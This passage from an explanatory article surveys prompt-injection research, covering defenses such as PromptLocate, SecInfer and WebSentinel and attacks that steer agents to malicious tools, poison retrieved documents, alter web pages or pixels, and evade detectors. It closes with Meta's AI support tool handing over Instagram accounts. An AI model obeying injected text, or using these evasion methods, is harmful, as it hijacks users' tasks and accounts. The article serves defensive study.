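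Against seven existing attacks on the 2023 tasks, PromptLocate identified text that closely matched the true injected prompt, with word-overlap scores of 0.94 to 0.98 out of 1. Removing that text lowered the ASV from between 0.28 and 0.50 to 0.08 or less. Some of the remaining ASV is accidental, as in the 2025 tests.

Whether the original task works again matters more to the user. The figures below cover four of the seven tasks and are averaged over existing and adaptive attacks.

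| Target task | Clean data | Contaminated data | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam detection | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Sentiment analysis | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Summarization | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Grammar correction | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Recovery restored at least 85% of the original performance on every task in this benchmark. It was less effective in a simulated Slack workspace, where an AI agent scored 0.90 without an attack, 0.62 under attack and 0.71 after recovery.

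PromptLocate can also help trace an attacker. In one experiment, the researchers split an injected prompt across three fake product reviews and mixed them with seven real ones. Checking each review separately worked badly, but PromptLocate missed 2% to 4% of the fake reviews and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the real ones. A shop could then remove the flagged reviews and look into the accounts behind them.

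Jia and colleagues designed eight adaptive attacks. Some blur the boundary between the attacker's text and the rest, some are meant to evade the retrained detector, and some break the assumptions of the third step. The overlap scores stayed between 0.84 and 0.96 on the paper's two similarity measures, and the ASV after removal never exceeded 0.09. But the two attacks aimed at the detector were weak even before removal, with ASVs of 0.24 and 0.14, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary Combined Attack. The defense's success against them is therefore not strong evidence of robustness.

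All eight tests also assume that a detector has already flagged the data. An attack that evades the detector never reaches PromptLocate, and Choudhary and colleagues showed that such attacks exist. Even after detection, traces of the injected prompt may survive and still divert the model. Jia and colleagues describe the service provider's dilemma: discard flagged data and leave the task undone, or use the cleaned data and accept a small risk. In the review example, using the cleaned data makes sense because a slightly flawed summary does little harm, but there is more reason to discard the data when an application makes payments.

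### SecInfer

In its 2025 evaluation, the group found every prevention defense it tested inadequate. Later that year, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed a new one in *SecInfer*, so Gong had not given up on prevention. Without retraining the model, their method uses more computation to make several attempts at each answer, in the hope that at least one will escape the attacker's influence.

First, the model answers the same prompt five times. Each time, the application adds a system prompt chosen at random from a small set. The system prompt tells the model to reason before answering and suggests a way to do so, such as reading the question slightly differently. The model also chooses its words with some randomness, but this alone gives little protection, because a strong injection can make the attacker's answer the most likely one in every attempt.

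The second step uses the target task to choose among the answers. If the task has a fixed set of permitted answers, SecInfer discards any other answers and takes the most common one that remains. For open-ended tasks, it groups similar answers and picks a typical one from each group. A second model, the judge, then selects the one that best fits the user's instruction, or none. SecInfer can therefore return the correct answer even if four of the five attempts followed the attacker's instructions. A plain majority vote would fail in that case, and in the tests, attack success rates with majority voting were 0.34 to 0.45 under Combined Attack.

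SecInfer kept the average attack success rate at 0.02 or below across four models, seven existing attacks and six target tasks. The next table compares it with other defenses under an optimization-based attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using averages of the paper's results over the six tasks.

| Defense | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
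| Meta-SecAlign | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| DataSentinel with PromptLocate | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| SecInfer | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| SecInfer with Meta-SecAlign | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

SecInfer combined with a retrained model gave the best result, even though the retrained model did badly alone. DataSentinel with PromptLocate also did well, but this was the group's own retest, and the attack targeted the application's model without trying to evade the detector. In the same paper, PromptArmor did almost no better than no defense under Combined Attack. PromptArmor, which Gong coauthored with another team, uses a language model to find and remove injected prompts.

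SecInfer took 0.61 seconds per sample on one graphics processor, about seven times as long as the undefended model. Running its five attempts across five processors reduced this to 0.22 seconds.

Some of the near-zero attack success rates follow from the choice of tasks. Three of the six target tasks permit only the answers A, B, C and D, while the injected tasks call for outputs such as "spam" or a summary. SecInfer automatically discards such outputs on those three tasks, so the attacker had almost no chance of success. The low success rates on the open-ended tasks are more informative because those tasks are a harder test of the defense.

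Liu and colleagues also ran six adaptive attacks, including some that target the judge. None had an average success rate above 0.06, but several badly damaged the user's task. When the attacker knew the secret system prompts, utility fell to between 0.01 and 0.12 on all six tasks, which is again a denial of service. The researchers recommend keeping the system prompts confidential. That is sensible in practice, but by the group's own standard, a defense should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Against such an attacker, SecInfer prevents hijacking but does not keep the application useful.

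The hiring example shows another weakness in SecInfer. "Yes" is a permitted answer to the manager's question about PyTorch, so SecInfer would not discard it, and the applicant would win the vote if most of the five attempts output it. The paper acknowledges the general problem. When sentiment analysis was both the target and the injected task, SecInfer lowered the attack success rate only from 0.90 to 0.79. DataSentinel fails on the same pairing when the attacker adapts, and Jia and colleagues expect PromptLocate to have limited effectiveness there too. Attackers have good reason to choose such tasks because a spammer wants a spam filter to output "non-spam" and an applicant wants a screening tool to answer "yes".

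## Agents, retrieved documents and provable guarantees

Most of the tests so far involve a model that reads some text and writes an answer. An AI agent also calls tools (other programs, such as a browser or an email client), reads what they return and decides what to do next, often many times for a single request. In July 2026, Gong told Kingery that an agent can merge information from many sources into one prompt, and that if any of it comes from an untrusted source, "an attacker can manipulate the whole prompt". Gong's lecture slides list the internet, the results of tool calls and the agent's environment as untrusted sources.

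In the notation of the 2023 definition, the agent's data is a chain of pieces, xₜ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ, and the attacker needs to control only one. Ruiqi Wang, Yuqi Jia and Gong designed ObliInjection (2026) for such an attacker, who may not know where the contaminated piece will appear among the others. Gong's remark to Kingery is about what an attacker can do. How often such attacks work depends on the agent and the source.

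### Steering an agent to the wrong tool

Some agents choose from a large library of tools, each with a short document giving its name and description. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, a paper that Gong coauthored, describe the choice in two steps. For a user's request q, a retriever picks the k documents from the library D that are most similar to it:

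Dₖ = the k documents d in D with the highest Sim(f_q(q), f_d(d)).

Here f_q and f_d turn the request and the document into vectors, and Sim measures how close the vectors are. The agent's model then reads the request and the k documents and names one tool.

The attacker publishes a malicious tool on an open platform and wants agents to choose it for a common task, such as checking the weather. To succeed, the retriever has to shortlist the tool's document, and the model then has to choose the tool. Shi and colleagues assume the attacker cannot see the other tools, the retriever, the model or the user's wording, and cannot send the agent test queries. The optimization-based attacks on StruQ and SecAlign needed far more access.

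Shi and colleagues prepared the attack on stand-in models and tested it on eight LLMs and four retrievers. On MetaTool, one of two benchmarks, the attack prepared on Llama-3.3-70B got the malicious tool's document onto the shortlist every time, and GPT-4o chose the tool in 96.43% of cases. The rate may be lower for current agents, because GPT-4o is an old model and Hofer and colleagues found that attacks tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

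The defenses did little to stop the attack. One version succeeded 99.71% of the time against StruQ, and SecAlign failed as well. Known-answer detection did not identify the malicious documents. A perplexity detector, set to flag fewer than 1% of harmless documents, missed 85.71% of the malicious ones from that same version.

StruQ's failure is understandable, because it trains a model to ignore instructions in the data, whereas a tool's description is supposed to influence the agent. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent has to learn how to use any tool from its documentation. A model that picks the malicious tool is still doing the user's task of picking a tool, but it is relying on a dishonest description. Reviewing each tool before admitting it to the library would help, but Shi and colleagues cite research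 showing that a malicious tool can change its description after the agent has approved it.

### Retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has the same two-step structure. A retriever finds the documents most similar to the user's question, and the model answers from them. Shi and colleagues borrowed part of their approach from PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants texts in a RAG system's document collection. Gong's frequent coauthor Jinyuan Jia co-wrote the PoisonedRAG paper, but Gong did not.

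Gong's general model covers RAG without modification, since the retrieved documents are part of xₜ. It also distinguishes two threats that are both called "poisoning". Under the 2023 definition, a planted document is a prompt injection if it orders the LLM to recommend a certain product, but not if it only states a falsehood about the product, for the same reason that a false claim on a résumé is not. A defense that looks for instructions can detect only the first kind of document, and an LLM that never followed instructions in its data could still repeat the falsehood.

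### Web pages that misdirect an agent

A web agent carries out requests such as booking a flight by reading pages, clicking and typing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, with Gong as senior author, describe each step as

aₜ = f(oₜ, pᵤ, pₛ, Hₜ),

where aₜ is the next action, oₜ is what the agent observes of the page, pᵤ and pₛ are the user's and the developer's prompts, and Hₜ is the list of earlier actions, which some agents leave out. The attacker changes the page, and therefore oₜ, so that the agent takes an action of the attacker's choosing. That action can lead to others. An agent that changes the email address on its user's Reddit account, for example, gives the attacker the verification codes and with them the account.

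Liu and colleagues collected six published attacks. The success rates are the highest that each attack's designers reported. They were measured in different settings, so they cannot be used to rank the attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Highest reported success |
|---|---|---|
| VWA-Adv | A product image, so that its automatic caption misleads the agent | 67% |
| EIA | A page element, so that the agent enters personal data there | 70% |
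| Pop-up | A pop-up window that the agent clicks | 86% |
| WASP | A Reddit post or an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects | 97.6% |
| WebInject | The page's pixels, too slightly for a person to notice | 99.9% |
| VPI | Pop-ups, emails or messages | 100% |

WebInject comes from Gong's group, and his slides show an agent clicking at quite different points on the clean page and the altered one. The attacker must own the website or have compromised it. The attacker also needs the parameters of the agent's model, so the 99.9% figure applies to agents built on open models.

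WebInject resembles what Gong's lecture calls an adversarial example, because it changes only the data and contains no instruction. Gong's slides still label it prompt injection, presumably because the agent ends up doing what the attacker wants. A detector trained to find instructions has none to detect in WebInject.

In WAInjectBench, Liu and colleagues confirmed this by testing 12 detectors on 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless texts, and 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images. Two people read every malicious text and agreed that 601 contained an explicit instruction, which leaves 390 that did not. Some detectors caught explicit instructions and visible changes to images with moderate to high accuracy, but they largely failed on texts without instructions and on invisible changes to images. Combining detectors caught more attacks but also raised slightly more false alarms, and some attacks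 evaded both text and image detectors.

### WebSentinel

In response, the group built *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a detector for whole web pages based on the idea that an injected element usually does not fit its page. For example, a news article would not normally contain a pop-up with instructions for an AI agent, or a second copy of a form already on the page.

WebSentinel first extracts the parts of a page that an attacker might have added, which fall into eight types, including forms, comments, pop-ups, emails and code that redraws pixels. It finds most of them by their patterns in the page's source code, but uses a language model to find pop-ups, whose code varies too much to match this way. A second model then checks each part, alongside a shortened version of the page, for whether it duplicates something, pressures or misleads the reader, or asks for sensitive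 data without good reason. If any part does any of these things, WebSentinel flags the page and reports that part as the injection.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 3,698 contaminated and 1,252 clean pages, with GPT-4o as both models. The table gives part of their results.

| Detector | Accuracy | EIA pages missed | WebInject pages missed | Clean comment and issue pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
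| WebSentinel | 0.991 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| PromptArmor | 0.871 | 0.018 | 0.114 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o, shown a screenshot | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.999 | 0.005 |
| BrowseSafe, trained on web pages | 0.719 | 0.743 | 0.890 | 0.005 |
| DataSentinel | 0.425 | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.955 |

The accuracy figures are averages over ten groups with very different numbers of pages. If every page counted equally, PromptArmor would score about 0.93 and WebSentinel 0.99, so WebSentinel still leads, but by less than the table suggests. DataSentinel caught every EIA page, but it also flagged every page in the matching clean group, so it could not tell the two apart. WebSentinel was also much better than PromptLocate at finding the injected part. The overlap between the reported and true parts averaged 0.987 out of 1 for WebSentinel and 0.173 for PromptLocate.

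Detection depends on both steps. When the second model read the whole page without the extraction step, it missed 62% of EIA pages and flagged 40% of ordinary clean ones. When it received the extracted parts without the rest of the page, it missed 50% and flagged 55%. Shortening the page reduced the text to be read to one-eleventh of its length and did not reduce accuracy.

The extraction step also seems to be WebSentinel's weakest point. Its eight types match the attacks in the test, and it recognizes WebInject by the browser command that attack uses to redraw the page. An attack that enters a page by some other route would never reach the second step. In *WARD*, a paper on a rival detector, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that WebSentinel reads only text and cannot detect attacks that appear only in the screenshot. WebSentinel catches WebInject only because that attack leaves code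 in the page. The objection is stronger for VWA-Adv, where the change is inside an image that a seller uploads. WebSentinel was not tested on that attack, although WAInjectBench includes it.

Wang and colleagues tested WebSentinel against one adaptive attack, the existing AgentVigil, which rewrites the injected text up to 20 times. WebSentinel's miss rate rose only from 0.007 to 0.020. The attack's success against the agent fell from 0.640 to 0.060, because text mild enough to pass the checks did less harm. These results are encouraging, but they cover one attack on one group of pages, well short of the varied testing that Gong's group demands of others. Wang and colleagues name stronger adaptive attacks as future work.

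Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harder test in *BrowseSafe++*, a study from the AI search company Perplexity and Purdue University. The test contains 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether an injection is present. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection comes from a live website. Most injections on real websites are weak, and they succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when copied unchanged. When the researchers let a program revise them in response to the agent's behavior, the average success rate rose to 78.79%.

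The clean pages in BrowseSafe++ were difficult too. The best general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of them. If these errors are independent, an agent that opens ten clean pages would face at least one false alarm about 78% of the time, so a rule to stop at every flag would make it nearly useless. Two small detectors that Chen and colleagues trained on the paired pages had false positive rates of 1.35% to 7.40%. Some models also recognized an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection while working on a task.

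### Has Gong called for provable guarantees?

The evidence for DataSentinel, PromptLocate, SecInfer and WebSentinel is all experimental, and shows how often known attacks fail. A provable guarantee would show that no attack within a stated threat model can succeed. Gong has worked on such guarantees for other problems. Duke University lists him as principal investigator on "Provably Secure Machine Learning", an Army Research Office grant that ran from 2021 to 2025. The title of his 2025 to 2029 National Science Foundation project, "Securing LLMs against Prompt Injection Attacks", does not mention proof.

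It is unclear whether Gong thinks prompt injection needs a provable defense. Jia and colleagues' 2025 evaluation describes the aim of prevention as systems that are secure by design, and Gong's slides refer to ensuring correctness under attack. These phrases describe only the goal of prevention. StruQ and SecAlign share that goal but offer no proof, and both failed.

Certified robustness, the usual kind of proof in machine learning, would be hard to transfer to prompt injection. It guarantees that a classifier's answer cannot change as long as the attacker alters the input by less than a stated amount, but in prompt injection the attacker can put any text into the data. A proof that assumes a limit on the number of contaminated sources is more promising. If an application answered a yes-or-no question separately from each of ten documents and took a majority vote, one contaminated document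 could not overturn a result of nine to one. But many tasks require reading the documents together, and the proof would fail if the attacker controlled enough of them.

### Guarantees from the design of the system

Other researchers look for guarantees outside the model. Christodorescu and colleagues, who work at Google and several universities, think provable defenses built on a component as unpredictable as an LLM are "perhaps impossible". A monitor that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still lets 1% through, and attackers can search for those requests. By this argument, even WebSentinel's accuracy of 0.991 gives no assurance against someone who can keep trying. Christodorescu's coauthors include Sarthak Choudhary, whose attack defeated known-answer detection.

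They would rather treat the model as untrusted and let ordinary software enforce the rules. In two such designs, CaMeL and FIDES, the agent first writes a short program to carry out the user's request. Before the program runs, conventional security tools can check the order of its steps (control flow) and trace where each piece of data comes from and goes (information flow).

Suppose a user asks an agent to find emails about an event, summarize them and save the summary. If the system fixes those three steps as a program before the model reads any email, an instruction hidden in an email cannot add a fourth step that forwards the inbox to a stranger. This holds however the attacker words the instruction, as long as the surrounding software works correctly and the program came from trusted text alone.

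The assurance covers only actions, so the content of an answer can still be wrong. The hidden instruction could distort the summary. In the hiring example, the program would correctly read the résumé, ask the model about PyTorch and report its answer, but that answer could still be the "yes" the applicant wanted. A fixed program also wouldn't help if a malicious tool's description had already influenced which tool the agent included.

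Such designs also make agents less flexible. CaMeL and FIDES need tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email", while many web agents only click and type. A rule about clicking at a certain point on the screen protects very little. ceLLMate, a design for browser agents, therefore applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to the website, but it relies on information from the site's developers. Somebody also has to decide what the agent may do in each task. If a user asks an agent to comment on a GitLab issue and then summarize it, the permissions should change between the two requests, and the agent may by then have read untrusted text. Clearing its memory is safe but discards useful work. An agent held to a fixed plan cannot follow up on what it discovers, for instance that the issue depends on another one the user would want to know about.

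### The Instagram accounts

Ordinary software checks matter even without prompt injection. In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support tool for locked-out users. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram Accounts* reported that hackers shared a video in which one of them asked the chatbot to link a target's account to a new email address. Accounts taken over at the time included that of the Obama White House. The Decoder reports that Meta counted at least 20,225 compromised accounts over nearly seven weeks. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) cites a *New York Times* figure of about 34,000 affected accounts, roughly 20,000 of them compromised.

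Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the tool "functioned as intended". According to the letter, a bug in separate code kept the system from checking whether the email address belonged to the account, so it sent password reset links to strangers. Meta has an interest in blaming a bug instead of its AI, but 404 Media's account also describes people who simply asked.

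The attacker here was the user, and the tool carried out the request it received. Indirect prompt injection, by contrast, reaches an honest user's agent through someone else's data. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have sent the link, and a detector would have received an ordinary request for help. Authorization failed because nothing established that the person asking had a right to the account. Testing failed too, since a trial request with the wrong email address should have exposed the bug before launch. Meta wrote that it would repair the check before relaunching the tool.

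### Several defenses together

Kingery reports that Gong and his colleagues are developing several kinds of defense, such as more robust models, monitoring of inputs at run time and tools that locate a malicious prompt. Gong described the goal as "a comprehensive set of defenses" for users and the systems they rely on, in hiring and wherever people use agents. His group's results give some support to combining defenses. SecInfer worked best together with a retrained model, and combined detectors caught more attacks in WAInjectBench. But some attacks in that benchmark evaded every type of detector, and each added detector brings its own false alarms. Kingery's examples all concern the model or the text it reads. An agent that can reset passwords also needs ordinary code that limits what it may do and for whom.
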